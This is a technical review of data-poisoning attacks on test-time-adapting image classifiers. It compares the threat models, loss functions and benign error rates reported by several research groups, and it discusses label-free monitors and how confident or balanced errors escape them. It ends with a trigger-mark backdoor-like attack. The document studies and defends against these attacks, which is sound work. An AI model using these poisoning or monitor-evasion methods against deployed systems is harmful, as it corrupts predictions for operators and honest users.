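DUA and TTT recovered fully or almost fully, but only after receiving many more benign pictures than malicious ones. DUA gives each new picture less weight, so early malicious pictures affect the model much more than the benign ones that follow. When 500 benign pictures followed the attack, DUA recovered almost equally well from 50 and 500 malicious pictures.

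TTT recovered faster on uncorrupted pictures than on pictures with glass blur. After 400 malicious inputs, 50 benign ones raised accuracy on uncorrupted pictures from 80.40% to 90.60%. On glass blur, accuracy was 24.00% before the benign inputs, 22.40% after 50 of them, and 66.40% after 2,000. Recovery may have been slow because benign pictures produce small rotation losses and therefore small corrections, but Cong and colleagues do not report what those losses were after an attack.

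Tent and RPL regained only part of what they had lost, so these two results do not establish Cong and colleagues' conclusion that recovery from their attacks is inevitable. Tent was still eight points behind a model that had never been attacked, and three points below where it had started. More benign batches might have closed the gap, but the experiment stopped at 40. A real attacker could also send more malicious images during recovery.

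Hoang and colleagues say that a collapsed model, meaning one that has stopped predicting at least one class altogether, cannot recover and that the operator has to restore the source parameters. Cong and colleagues' results show that a badly degraded model can recover, but they do not show whether a collapsed one can, because accuracy is not broken down by predicted class.

### Why high-entropy inputs do damage

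Cong and colleagues explain the attack on Tent by saying that images the model is uncertain about teach it wrong information, and they note that malicious images had larger losses on the target than benign ones. Su and colleagues add that high-entropy inputs produce large updates, but for Tent this cannot be true when entropy is at its maximum. If all $C$ classes are equally likely, $\log p_j=-\log C$ and $H=\log C$, so the derivative of the entropy with respect to each logit, $-p_j(\log p_j+H)$, is zero. The gradients for the scales and shifts are then zero too, so if the attack worked perfectly on the target, its images would produce no new update.

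Slightly less uncertain predictions behave differently. Suppose one of ten classes has probability $p$ and the other nine share the rest equally. The push on the leading logit then has size

$$p(1-p)\,\log\frac{9p}{1-p}$$

This is 0 at $p=0.10$, 0.28 at 0.30, 0.64 at its peak near 0.67, and 0.07 at 0.99. Moderately confident predictions therefore produce the largest updates.

Imperfect transfer could leave malicious pictures in that range, because an alteration that makes the surrogate's prediction almost uniform will usually have a weaker effect on the target. Cong and colleagues plot losses for Tent that reach only about 0.8, while the maximum entropy for ten classes is 2.30. In the example above, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a leading probability of about 0.84 and a push 80% as strong as the peak. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the plotted losses are averages over a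 batch. A batch in which a third of the predictions were uniform and the rest certain would also average about 0.8, but it would produce hardly any update.

RPL suffered less damage than Tent, which needs a separate explanation because a nearly uniform prediction can still update a model that uses RPL. The gradient of RPL's loss with respect to the leading logit has magnitude $p^{q}(1-p)$. With $q=0.8$, this is 0.14 at $p=0.10$, about half its peak of 0.29. Cong and colleagues attribute the lesser damage to RPL's smaller range of loss values, but a smaller range does not necessarily mean smaller gradients.

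A large update is also not necessarily harmful. If an alteration lowers the probability of the correct label from 95% to 60%, Tent's next step pushes it back up. Cong and colleagues themselves observe that benign corrupted pictures have larger losses than uncorrupted ones, and adapting to those pictures usually improves accuracy on others like them. Su and colleagues note that maximum entropy does not guarantee a wrong pseudo-label.

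Two of their attacks on a CIFAR-10-C stream allow a fairly direct test of this. Both used the source model and 40 steps. One maximised entropy, following Cong and colleagues, while the other aimed for equal probabilities on every class except the correct one. Tent's benign error rate was 19.72% without an attack, 33.78% when the attack maximised entropy, and 63.00% when it left out the correct class. If Tent strengthens whichever class is slightly ahead, leaving out the correct class ensures that it strengthens an incorrect one. The direction of the update therefore seems to matter much more than high entropy alone.

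When Su and colleagues designed the same kind of inputs on the deployed model itself, Tent's error rate was 72.01%, so high-entropy attacks can work without imperfect transfer. The limits on pixel changes and on the number of steps can also keep predictions from reaching the point where the gradient vanishes.

Shifted batch statistics may contribute as well, through their effect on the gradients. For one channel, the gradient with respect to the scale is

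$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial\gamma}=\sum_i \frac{\partial H}{\partial y_i}\,\hat z_i$$

where $\hat z_i$ is a normalised value and $y_i$ the layer's output. Unusual statistics change both factors, so Tent may learn scales and shifts that suit malicious batches and work badly on benign ones. The statistics could not have harmed the measured predictions directly, since the evaluation batches contained only benign pictures and supplied their own mean and variance.

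Cong and colleagues did not measure the gradients on the target or test the attack with the batch statistics held fixed, so the contributions of imperfect transfer and shifted statistics remain unknown. They also did not vary the surrogate's similarity to the target while keeping everything else the same. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026), which studies language models that keep learning during a chat session, includes the kind of control that would help separate such causes. Attacks through chat succeeded more often with updates switched on than in matched sessions without them. Most of that increase disappeared when the model still answered the attacker's queries but updated on unrelated text, or on benign text about the same topic, so the increase came largely from what the model learned from the malicious text rather than from updating itself.

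## What an attacker can do without seeing other users' data

Su and colleagues (ICLR 2025) argue that the two attacks of 2023 made test-time adaptation look riskier than it is, because they relied on knowledge and opportunities that a customer of a real service would lack. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) object specifically to the assumption that the attacker knows the correct labels of other people's pictures. Each paper presents a stronger attack that avoids the assumptions it criticises. Their results seem to conflict, since Su and colleagues found that some methods resist attack far better than others, while Rifat and colleagues found five methods about equally vulnerable.

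### Four conditions for a realistic attack

Su and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot read the model's current parameters, because these change on the operator's server with every batch. Their attacker does have the architecture and the source model. Assuming this access is reasonable if the operator started from a well-known public model, but less so if a company trained its own classifier. Cong and colleagues' attacker has neither and works from data that resembles the training data, so Su and colleagues' attack, though newer, assumes more access to the model.

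The attacker also cannot see benign inputs, since a cloud service does not normally show customers each other's uploads. Su and colleagues add that optimising against the victim's own batch may only distort that batch's statistics, which is little evidence that the adaptation itself has learned something harmful.

Another condition is that the attack happens during normal use. Su and colleagues classify the attack of Cong and colleagues as offline, because the attacker designs the inputs on a fixed surrogate model and sends them before any benign inputs arrive. This description fits Cong and colleagues' best-known experiments, but not their experiments with mixed streams or their threat model, in which the attacker can't control the order in which inputs arrive.

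Finally, the attacker should send only a limited share of the inputs, and every input they send should count towards that budget, including harmless ones that only probe the model. Su and colleagues set no figure for the limit and leave this requirement out of their own comparison of attacks. In their main experiments, half of all inputs are malicious. On a service that handles 3,000 pictures a second, an attacker would have to send 5.4 million pictures an hour to reach that share.

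| | Wu and colleagues | Cong and colleagues | Su and colleagues | Rifat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | current parameters | similar training data | source model and returned probabilities | current parameters; source model only in a weaker version |
| Sight of benign inputs | yes, in the main tests | no | no | yes, without correct labels |
| Arrival of malicious inputs | in the victim's batch | mostly before benign inputs | between benign batches | in the victim's batch |
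| Malicious share | 0.5–64% of the batch | all inputs during the main attacks; 10–20% in mixed streams | 50%; also 10% and 20% | 20% of the batch; also 5–40% |
| Largest change to a colour value | unlimited in the main tests | 32/255 | about 77/255 | 8/255 |

No attack in the table is the most realistic on every row. Su and colleagues give their attacker the least access to other users' data, but also the largest share of traffic in a mixed stream and a generous limit on visible changes. They argue, with some examples, that these changes are hidden in heavily corrupted pictures, but they report no test with human inspectors.

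### A surrogate that follows the deployed model

Attackers who cannot see a model's parameters often estimate its gradients by sending many slightly different versions of one image and comparing the outputs. This works badly on an adapting model because each query changes the model. Su and colleagues' attacker instead keeps a private copy of the source model and updates it to match the deployed model's outputs.

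After each malicious batch $M$, the service returns class probabilities $h(x;\theta_t)$ for the attacker's own pictures. The attacker then adjusts the surrogate's parameters $\hat\theta$ to reduce

$$L_{\text{dist}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x\in M}\frac12\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\theta_t)\,\|\,h(x;\hat\theta)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\hat\theta)\,\|\,h(x;\theta_t)\big)\Big]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. It depends on which distribution comes first, so the formula averages both orders. Suppose the service gives a picture a 90% probability of being a stop sign and 10% of being a speed limit sign, while the surrogate gives 70% and 30%. The two divergences are 0.116 and 0.154, so the loss is 0.135. The attacker takes ten gradient steps to reduce this loss over the whole batch, then uses the updated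 surrogate to design the next malicious batch.

Designing a batch takes 40 steps of pixel changes, all on the attacker's own computer. Against Tent on CIFAR-10-C, 10 steps produced a benign error rate of 66.95%, and going beyond 20 did not raise it further. This attacker therefore needs much less computation than Wu and colleagues' attacker, who takes 500 steps. The attacker can also prepare the next batch without rushing to alter one already waiting on the server.

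The surrogate was about as useful to the attacker as the real parameters. The strongest attack on Tent gave a benign error rate of 73.86% with the surrogate and 73.62% with the deployed model. Iftee and colleagues later used a similar surrogate in the federated setting. The attack still worked, though an attacker with full access did more damage.

### Malicious inputs with ordinary features

An attacker who cannot see benign pictures has to make changes that carry over to them. Su and colleagues first considered using the attacker's own clean pictures as stand-ins, placed in the same simulated batch as the malicious ones. This tended to produce malicious pictures whose internal features were far from those of ordinary pictures. The malicious pictures harmed the stand-ins mainly through the shared batch statistics and had little effect on pictures in a separate batch. The stand-ins also took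 up half of the attacker's inputs.

The final attack drops the stand-ins and requires each malicious picture to keep roughly the same features as the clean picture it came from. Before each normalisation layer, the attacker computes the mean and covariance of the features across all positions in the picture, once for the clean version and once for the altered one. Treating both as Gaussian distributions, the attacker penalises the KL divergence between them. For a single channel with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the clean picture, and $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ in the altered one, this is

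$$\ln\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2}-\frac12$$

If both standard deviations are 1, the penalty is 0.02 when the mean shifts by 0.2 and 0.5 when it shifts by 1, so it allows small shifts but strongly discourages large ones. The penalty's weight at each layer starts at zero and grows as long as the features at that layer differ.

Su and colleagues give two reasons for the constraint. The more convincing one is that if a malicious picture has ordinary features in the early layers but leads to a wrong prediction, the update strengthens a wrong association between those features and that prediction, which affects later benign pictures with similar features. The other reason, from learning theory, is that if malicious and benign pictures have the same feature distribution, an attack that succeeds on the malicious ones should also succeed on the benign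 ones. But the distributions cannot be identical before the model adapts, because the surrogate already misclassifies the malicious pictures while getting most ordinary ones right.

In experiments against Tent on CIFAR-10-C, the constraint strengthened attacks that aim for confident errors. It raised the benign error rate from 20.22% to 54.07% with an up-to-date surrogate, and from 19.26% to 38.09% with the unchanged source model. For an attack that aims for uncertainty, the constraint added only about one point with an up-to-date surrogate, and it lowered the error rate from 63.00% to 37.27% with the source model.

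### Uncertain predictions and balanced errors

Su and colleagues' high-entropy objective is the one described earlier, which aims for equal probabilities on every class except the correct one. For a picture whose correct label is $y$, among $K$ classes, the attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{high}}=-\sum_{k\ne y}\frac{1}{K-1}\log p_k$$

With ten classes, each wrong class would ideally get 11.1%. The attacker needs the correct label only for their own picture, which they can choose or label themselves.

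A method that ignores inputs the model is uncertain about would discard many such pictures. The other objective is therefore designed to cause confident mistakes. The simplest version would push every picture towards the wrong class that the model currently considers most likely, but this would concentrate the malicious pictures in a few classes. Some TTA methods give less weight to inputs from overrepresented classes, and without such a safeguard the model might collapse.

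To avoid this, the attacker keeps a running table of how often the surrogate confuses each pair of classes and uses it to assign each true class $y$ its own wrong class $m(y)$. The loss is $-\log p_{m(y)}$. For example, the attacker might alter stop signs to look like speed limits, speed limits to look like yield signs, and yield signs to look like stop signs. All three labels still appear about equally often, but every update trains the model to misclassify signs.

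### Benign error rates under attack

Su and colleagues tested seven TTA methods in continual adaptation, using images at the highest corruption severity. The source models were a wide residual network for CIFAR-10-C, a ResNeXt for CIFAR-100-C and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet-C. The methods were Tent, RPL, CoTTA, EATA, SAR, TTAC and ROID. EATA adapts only on selected inputs and limits how far the model can drift from the source model. SAR filters out noisy inputs and favours parameter values where small changes have little effect. TTAC aligns features with those of the source data, and ROID repeatedly blends the adapted model with the source model.

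The table gives benign error rates in per cent when malicious batches arrive at regular intervals and make up half of all inputs.

| CIFAR-10-C | No attack | Confident errors | High entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.81 | 43.81 | 43.81 |
| Tent | 19.72 | 54.07 | 73.86 |
| RPL | 21.00 | 51.99 | 72.40 |
| EATA | 18.03 | 45.20 | 29.73 |
| TTAC | 17.41 | 34.00 | 18.67 |
| SAR | 18.94 | 26.80 | 24.56 |
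| CoTTA | 16.46 | 18.12 | 17.54 |
| ROID | 16.37 | 19.06 | 17.00 |

The most damaging attack objective depends on the adaptation method. High-entropy inputs nearly quadrupled Tent's error rate, while neither objective raised CoTTA's by as much as two points. Confident errors harmed EATA, which screens out uncertain inputs, much more than high-entropy inputs did. On CIFAR-100-C, however, the high-entropy attack did more damage to SAR (56.09%, compared with 43.25% for confident errors).

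CoTTA was less resistant on ImageNet-C. A simple attack that only maximised the surrogate's error on the malicious pictures raised CoTTA's benign error rate from 63.02% to 68.83%. When the attacker concentrated the malicious batches in a short period, the rate rose from 62.51% to 72.39%. Concentrating them made little difference to Tent on CIFAR-10-C, where the high-entropy attack produced an error rate of 74.93% instead of 73.86%.

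Inputs that fool the model do not necessarily corrupt its later predictions. AutoAttack, a strong standard evasion method, raised Tent's error rate on benign CIFAR-10-C inputs to only 26.29%. An adapted version of Wu and colleagues' attack reached 26.04%, and an adapted version of Cong and colleagues' attack reached 33.78%.

The weak result for the adapted version of Wu and colleagues' attack does not show that the attack would fail on a service that mixes customers' inputs. The attack depends on malicious and benign inputs sharing a batch. Su and colleagues' formal description puts them in one batch, but their appendix describes malicious inputs placed between benign batches. The adapted version was also at a disadvantage because it used the unchanged source model throughout and kept half of the attacker's pictures as clean stand-ins for benign inputs.

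The attacker's share of the stream mattered a great deal, as these benign error rates on CIFAR-10-C show.

| Malicious share | Tent, no attack | Tent, high entropy | EATA, confident errors | SAR, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.72 | 39.20 | 22.20 | 19.90 |
| 20% | 20.39 | 62.19 | 28.29 | 21.30 |
| 50% | 19.72 | 73.86 | 45.20 | 26.80 |

Su and colleagues conclude that their attacks work regardless of the share of inputs that are malicious. That conclusion is fair for Tent, whose error rate nearly doubled when 10% of inputs were malicious. At the same share, SAR's error rate rose by less than one percentage point, which an operator would have trouble distinguishing from ordinary variation. No experiment tested a share below 10%. On a service that handles 3,000 pictures a second, an attacker would have to submit more than a million pictures an hour to reach that share.

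### Attacked models and frozen models

An operator deciding whether to adapt needs to compare the attacked model with a frozen one. On CIFAR-10-C, the high-entropy attack left Tent and RPL about 30 points worse than the frozen model, and the confident-error attack left EATA slightly worse. The other four methods still did better than the frozen model under attack. When a tenth of the stream was malicious, even Tent did somewhat better than the frozen model.

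On ImageNet-C, every adapted model still had a lower error rate under attack than the frozen model. The frozen model's error rate was 82.08%, while Tent's was 63.49% without an attack and 78.03% under the high-entropy attack. The attack thus removed about 14.5 of the 18.6 points that Tent had gained, but switching adaptation off would still have raised the error rate by about four points. On milder corruption, where frozen models do better, an attack could more easily make adaptation the worse choice.

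On CIFAR-100-C, Tent had a higher error rate than the frozen model even without an attack, at 60.25% compared with 46.23%. The attack raised Tent's error rate to 92.08%, so it accounts for only about 32 of the 46 percentage points between attacked Tent and the frozen model. In their survey, Maharana and colleagues report an error rate of 34.2% for unattacked Tent on this benchmark, so its performance there must depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate.

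Two of the older attacks improved Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C. One of them, which pushed each malicious picture confidently towards the next class in the list, cut the error rate on benign pictures from 60.25% to 33.87%. The paper does not explain this, but a possible reason is that confident predictions produce almost no gradient under Tent, so filling half the stream with them slowed the damage that Tent was already doing to the model. Whatever the reason, a high error rate under attack is poor evidence of the attack's strength unless the same model works properly without the attack.

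Among the methods that worked on CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA and ROID stayed below 33% under every attack delivered at regular intervals. An operator could therefore have improved both accuracy and resistance to these attacks by choosing one of them instead of Tent.

### Services that return only labels

Su and colleagues' surrogate learns from the probabilities the service returns. If the service returned only the winning label, the attacker would often learn nothing about how the deployed model had changed. In the earlier example, both models label the picture a stop sign, so the label alone would not show that one gives it 90% and the other 70%. The attacker could still train the surrogate as if the label were certain, but that would push the surrogate's probability towards 100%, past the deployed model's.

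Su and colleagues did not test their attacks with label-only answers, but they did run them using the unchanged source model, which requires no answers from the service. The table below gives benign error rates in per cent for the more damaging objective in each case, with or without the feature constraint.

| | No attack | Source model only | Surrogate kept up to date | Deployed model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
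| CIFAR-10-C: Tent | 19.72 | 63.00 | 73.86 | 73.62 |
| CIFAR-10-C: EATA | 18.03 | 23.76 | 45.20 | 52.32 |
| CIFAR-10-C: SAR | 18.94 | 21.86 | 26.80 | 27.38 |
| CIFAR-100-C: Tent | 60.25 | 85.48 | 92.08 | 91.15 |
| CIFAR-100-C: EATA | 32.20 | 39.37 | 47.30 | 49.91 |
| CIFAR-100-C: SAR | 31.62 | 47.06 | 56.09 | 54.67 |

Withholding probabilities would do little to protect Tent, because an attacker who receives no output from the service can still raise Tent's error rate on CIFAR-10-C to 63%. It would protect EATA much more, since the attack raised EATA's error rate on the same benchmark by about 6 percentage points without feedback and 27 with it.

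These figures probably overstate the protection, because labels still carry some information. An attacker who guesses the TTA method could also run it on the surrogate with their own pictures, so that the surrogate drifts in roughly the same direction as the deployed model. Hoang and colleagues present an attack, Reusing Incorrect Predictions, that makes a model collapse without access to parameters, benign inputs or source data. It feeds the model inputs that the model has already misclassified, which an attacker who knows the right answers can identify from labels alone. Honest customers would also lose the confidence scores they use to decide when a person should check a prediction.

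### The Feature Collapse Attack

Rifat and colleagues drop only the assumption that the attacker knows the correct labels. Their main attacker still has the current parameters and can see every benign image in the batch, as a malicious insider might. Nguyen and Nguyen list this attack as grey-box with no access to user data, but that conflicts with Rifat and colleagues' paper, where the attack's loss is a sum over the benign images.

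An attacker who lacks the correct labels can use the model's own predictions instead. When Rifat and colleagues ran Wu and colleagues' attack this way on CIFAR-10-C, it nearly stopped working. Under recomputed statistics, the benign error rate was 19.98% without an attack, 34.11% when the attacker had correct labels and 21.04% with predicted ones. They attribute the drop to errors in the predictions, but about 80% of the predictions were right, so errors alone are unlikely to explain it. The result may also depend on when the attacker records the labels. If the attack takes new predictions at every step, it treats each prediction it has changed as correct, and the next step works to undo the change. An attacker who recorded the predictions once, before starting, might do much better. Rifat and colleagues do not specify which version they used.

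Their alternative, the Feature Collapse Attack (FCA), works on the features in the network's last layer before classification. In a well-trained network, the features of each class tend to form a tight cluster around the class average, all class averages lie at a similar distance from the overall average, and the network in effect assigns each picture to the nearest class average. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse. FCA tries to break it up for the benign pictures. Let $h_i$ be the features of benign picture $i$, $h_i'$ its features after the malicious pictures have influenced the model, $\mu_{\hat y_i}$ the average for its predicted class, $\mu_G$ the overall average of the batch and $p_i$ the probability of the predicted class. The attacker maximises

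$$L=\sum_i\Big[d(h_i,\mu_{\hat y_i})-d(h_i,\mu_G)+p_i\,d(h_i,h_i')\Big]$$

where $d$ is a distance based on the angle between two feature vectors. The terms move each picture away from the centre of its predicted class, towards the middle of all classes, and away from where it was before the attack. None of them needs a correct label.

Most of the effect comes from the last term. Under recomputed statistics on CIFAR-10-C, that term alone raised the error rate from 19.98% to 34.33%. The class-average term alone raised it to 21.21%, and all three terms together raised it to 38.87%. An attacker can therefore cause most of the damage without estimating any class averages, by making the features of benign pictures change as much as possible.

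The theorem behind the attack has a gap. It splits the risk into the chance that a prediction is already wrong and the chance that an attack can change a correct one. It calculates the second as the chance that a prediction can change multiplied by the chance that it is right, which is valid only if the two are independent. Suppose half of all predictions are easy to change and 60% of those are right, while the other half never change and are always right. The chance that an attack can change a correct prediction is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, but the theorem gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, because 80% of all predictions are right. This does not undermine the experimental results, because the theorem only motivates the attack's loss function.

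In the main experiments, 40 of the 200 pictures in each batch were malicious, and the attacker altered them almost invisibly over 100 steps. The table gives benign error rates in per cent, averaged over all 15 corruptions. The CIFAR results cover all five severity levels, and the ImageNet-C results cover only level three.

| | CIFAR-10-C: no attack | CIFAR-10-C: FCA | CIFAR-100-C: no attack | CIFAR-100-C: FCA | ImageNet-C: no attack | ImageNet-C: FCA |
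|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics | 19.98 | 38.87 | 51.44 | 64.03 | 43.78 | 51.06 |
| Tent | 19.72 | 37.95 | 49.39 | 62.21 | 42.33 | 50.63 |
| EATA | 23.05 | 40.15 | 52.56 | 63.97 | 43.38 | 49.06 |
| SAR | 19.70 | 37.33 | 49.39 | 62.12 | 43.37 | 50.22 |
| SoTTA | 20.27 | 38.37 | 50.01 | 63.23 | 42.82 | 50.33 |

SoTTA filters its inputs and, like SAR, favours stable parameter values, but it was no more resistant than the others. FCA raised error rates on CIFAR-10-C by three to five points more than Wu and colleagues' attack with correct labels, and by about the same amount on the larger datasets. It also worked with fewer malicious pictures. Ten in a batch of 200 raised Tent's error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 19.72% to 24.81%, and 20 raised it to 29.98%. The results do not include a frozen model, so they do not show whether an operator under this attack would do better to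 stop adapting.

Rifat and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the source model but not the current parameters. On CIFAR-10-C, the error rate FCA caused against Tent fell only from 37.95% to 35.98%, which they take as evidence that outdated parameters are nearly as good as current ones. But the error rate under recomputed statistics fell too, from 38.87% to 36.03%. That method never changes the parameters, so both attackers should have had the same model. Some other difference between the experiments, or ordinary variation, must explain this drop, and it could explain Tent's too. The weaker version also doesn't test an outsider, because the attacker can apparently still see the benign pictures.

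### Less vulnerable than believed, or vulnerable by method

Su and colleagues' claim that TTA is more robust than previously believed rests largely on how badly earlier attacks did under the study's conditions. The results of their own attack contradict the claim for Tent and RPL, which ended up far worse than a frozen model even though the attacker never saw a benign input or a current parameter. The claim is much better supported for CoTTA and ROID, which lost less than five points on both CIFAR benchmarks with half of the stream malicious, even when the malicious batches came close together. Vulnerability to attacks that work through lasting parameter updates therefore depends strongly on the TTA method.

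That conclusion does not apply to attacks through batch statistics. Rifat and colleagues' five methods differed by less than three points under attack on CIFAR-10-C, and the one that never updates its parameters was among the worst. The contrast is clearest for SAR. Malicious inputs in separate batches raised its error rate only to 26.80%, even though they made up half the stream. In a shared batch, malicious inputs raised it to 37.33% with a 20% share and much smaller pixel changes. This is not a controlled comparison, because the source models, the severity levels and the attacker's knowledge also differed. Still, a method that filters its updates has no obvious defence against inputs that distort the current batch's mean and variance.

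The same may be true of CoTTA and ROID. Averaging a teacher's weights or blending in the source model's weights slows changes to the parameters but does not limit a shift in the batch statistics. Neither study tested either method on batches that mix malicious and benign inputs, so the methods' strong results apply only when the attacker's inputs stay in separate batches.

An outsider's power inside a mixed batch is also less clear than either paper suggests. Su and colleagues' attacker cannot see benign inputs but does not appear to share a batch with them. Rifat and colleagues test an attacker who shares a batch and can see the other inputs in it. Wu and colleagues ran a limited test of an attacker who shares a batch without seeing the other inputs, and found clearly lower success with five malicious pictures. On a service with mixed batches, Su and colleagues' malicious inputs would also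 shift the statistics used for benign predictions, so their results may understate the damage there, even though 50% is an unrealistically large share.

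## Attacks on selected inputs, and how they might be detected

Researchers can measure the harm an attack does because they know the correct labels of their benchmark pictures. An operator usually doesn't know the correct labels of the pictures a deployed model receives, so the model's accuracy could halve without producing any error message. Staff could label a random sample by hand. If the model is right 80% of the time, 400 labelled pictures would be enough to estimate its accuracy to within about four percentage points. Only after the labelling is finished would the sample reveal an attack that ruins predictions for everyone, and it would almost certainly miss an attack on one picture in ten thousand.

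For continuous monitoring, operators need signals that don't depend on labels. An attacker who can guess which signals operators watch may be able to keep them nearly unchanged. Nguyen and Nguyen designed their attack to do this. It makes the model misclassify only inputs that carry a chosen mark, and is meant to keep all other predictions close to normal.

### Signals that need no labels

The simplest signal is how often the model predicts each label. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier that normally flags 0.1% of a clinic's X-rays and then, one week, flags 5%. The classifier has not changed, so the jump must come from a change in the X-rays. This reasoning fails for an adapting model, because an update could also have caused the jump.

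An attack can cause many errors without changing how often each label is predicted, even if the model is fixed. Suppose ten kinds of traffic sign are equally common. If an attack makes the model classify every stop sign as a speed limit sign, the predicted shares of those two labels become 0% and 20%, which is easy to notice. But if the attack also makes the model classify every speed limit sign as a stop sign, every label's share stays at 10% while a fifth of all predictions are wrong.

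A model's class probabilities contain more information than its predicted labels. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared the probabilities a classifier gave to new pictures with those it gave to source pictures, using a statistical test for each class. With 200 new pictures, these tests detected 51% of the simulated shifts, while a test on predicted labels alone detected 22%. Shifts that affected few pictures were hard to find. When a tenth of the pictures had changed, the detection rate was 28% with 200 pictures and 54% with 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues say they do not offer the approach as a defence against worst-case adversarial attacks.

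Operators who use TTA also expect their inputs to shift, which makes attacks harder to detect. An alarm that sounds whenever inputs differ from the training data would sound whenever there was fog. Checks that flag individual inputs as unusual would flag many benign corrupted images, and could miss malicious ones designed to have ordinary features or to look like natural weather.

Waiting for more data makes these tests more reliable but delays the alarm. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), which compares two existing monitoring tools, found that detection generally improved with larger windows of data. But an attack within a single batch could succeed before a large window fills.

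An operator can also run a frozen copy of the model and count how often it disagrees with the adapted one. Under severe shift the two disagree often even without an attack, so a few more disagreements would be hard to notice. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, Tent was 25 points more accurate than the frozen model at the highest severity, so the two must have labeled at least about a quarter of the pictures differently. The comparison is more informative under mild shift, where the two models should usually agree.

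Some failures cannot be detected from inputs and predictions alone. In experiments on models for tabular data, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) changed which labels were correct but not the inputs. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of ten datasets the detection score stayed within 0.03 of its value without this change. Attacks on adapting models instead change the model's behaviour while the correct labels stay the same, so an operator who keeps the source model can at least look for the change in behaviour.

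### Estimating the error rate of an adapting model

Two methods try to estimate how often an adapting model is wrong, instead of only whether its inputs have changed. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use the model's uncertainty, which they define as one minus the probability of its top class. For classification error, their lower bound is in its tightest form

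$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;P(\text{uncertain})-P_0(\text{uncertain but correct})$$

where $P$ is the average share over the stream so far and $P_0$ the share on labelled source data. Suppose 30% of predictions in the stream are uncertain, while on source data 5% were uncertain but correct. The error rate is then at least 25%. The alarm sounds when the lower bound, after a correction for sample size, exceeds the source error rate by more than a set tolerance, by default five percentage points.

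Tent makes predictions more confident over time, so a fixed threshold for "uncertain" would gradually stop working. Schirmer and colleagues therefore reset the threshold as the model adapts, using 1,000 labelled source images. On ImageNet-C with the strongest noise, the alarm went off within 25 steps for each TTA method they tested, and it did not go off on unshifted images. It also detected a model that had collapsed to predicting a single label.

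The bound depends on an assumption that an operator cannot check without labels. Roughly, uncertain but correct predictions must not become more common than they were on source data, unless confident mistakes offset the increase. Confident mistakes leave the bound still valid but less useful. If an attacker makes another 10% of predictions confidently wrong, the true error rate rises by ten points and the bound does not change. The bound also averages over the whole stream, so after 1,000 normal batches, ten batches of nothing but errors would raise the average error rate by less than one point.

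Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, estimate the error rate from how stable the predictions are. They run the adapted model several times with random parts of its internal outputs switched off, and count how often the label changes. A model that has failed to adapt can be wrong and still very confident, so this count alone would underestimate its errors. Such a model also tends to predict only a few labels. Lee and colleagues therefore use

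$$\text{error rate}\approx\left(\frac{E_{\text{avg}}}{E_{\max}}\right)^{-3}\times\text{share of changed labels}$$

where $E_{\text{avg}}$ is the entropy of the batch's average prediction and $E_{\max}$ its largest possible value. If 8% of labels change and the entropy is half its maximum, the estimate is $8\times 8\%=64\%$.

When the models adapted to each corruption separately, these estimates were off by an average of 5.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 8.6 on CIFAR-100-C and 9.6 on ImageNet-C. A baseline that used disagreement between models was off by 18.5, 44.9 and 65.4 points. In a case study, resetting the model whenever its estimated accuracy dropped improved its real accuracy by 11.7 points. But neither method is precise enough to detect a few extra errors in a large batch.

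### Marked inputs

In Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, a batch contains the attacker's pictures, ordinary pictures and a few pictures from other users that carry the attacker's mark. The attacker wants the model to give every marked picture one chosen label, whatever the picture shows. The attacker knows the source model's architecture and parameters but not the TTA method, the current parameters or anyone else's pictures.

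The two main marks in the experiments were a patch in each corner of the picture and a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. Without the attacker's pictures in the batch, pictures with either mark received the chosen label less than 4% of the time.

This attack resembles a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when an input contains a trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors by altering the training data or the model's weights before deployment. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker needs access to neither. Unlike a planted backdoor, though, the attack works only if the attacker's pictures are present when the marked one arrives. An investigator who later ran a marked picture through the source model would probably get a normal prediction, which would make the cause hard to find.

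Nguyen and Nguyen contrast this with earlier attacks, which they describe as affecting either all inputs or a whole class. That description is too broad, because Wu and colleagues' attack aimed at one picture and could spare the rest of the batch, although the attacker had to see the other pictures. Nguyen and Nguyen add a way to select victims without seeing them.

### The attack loss and the stealth loss

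The attacker designs the malicious pictures offline, over 500 rounds. Each round divides the attacker's own pictures at random into three groups: stand-ins for victims, $V$, which receive the mark; supporting pictures, $S$, whose pixels the attacker adjusts; and stand-ins for ordinary users' pictures, $B$. With hats for the marked and adjusted versions, the attack loss is

$$L_{\text{attack}}=\ell\big(f([\hat V,\hat S,B])\big|_{\hat V},\,y'\big)$$

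where $f$ is the source model, $\ell$ the cross-entropy and $y'$ the chosen label. The loss is low when the marked pictures receive that label. The stealth loss is

$$L_{\text{stealth}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p([V,S,B])\big|_B\;\big\|\;p([\hat V,\hat S,B])\big|_B\big)$$

where $p$ gives the class probabilities. It measures how much the predictions on ordinary pictures change when the mark and the adjustments are present. Because the groups change every round, the adjustments have to work in many different batches. Both losses use the source model's fixed parameters, so the attack is optimised to work through the batch's mean and variance.

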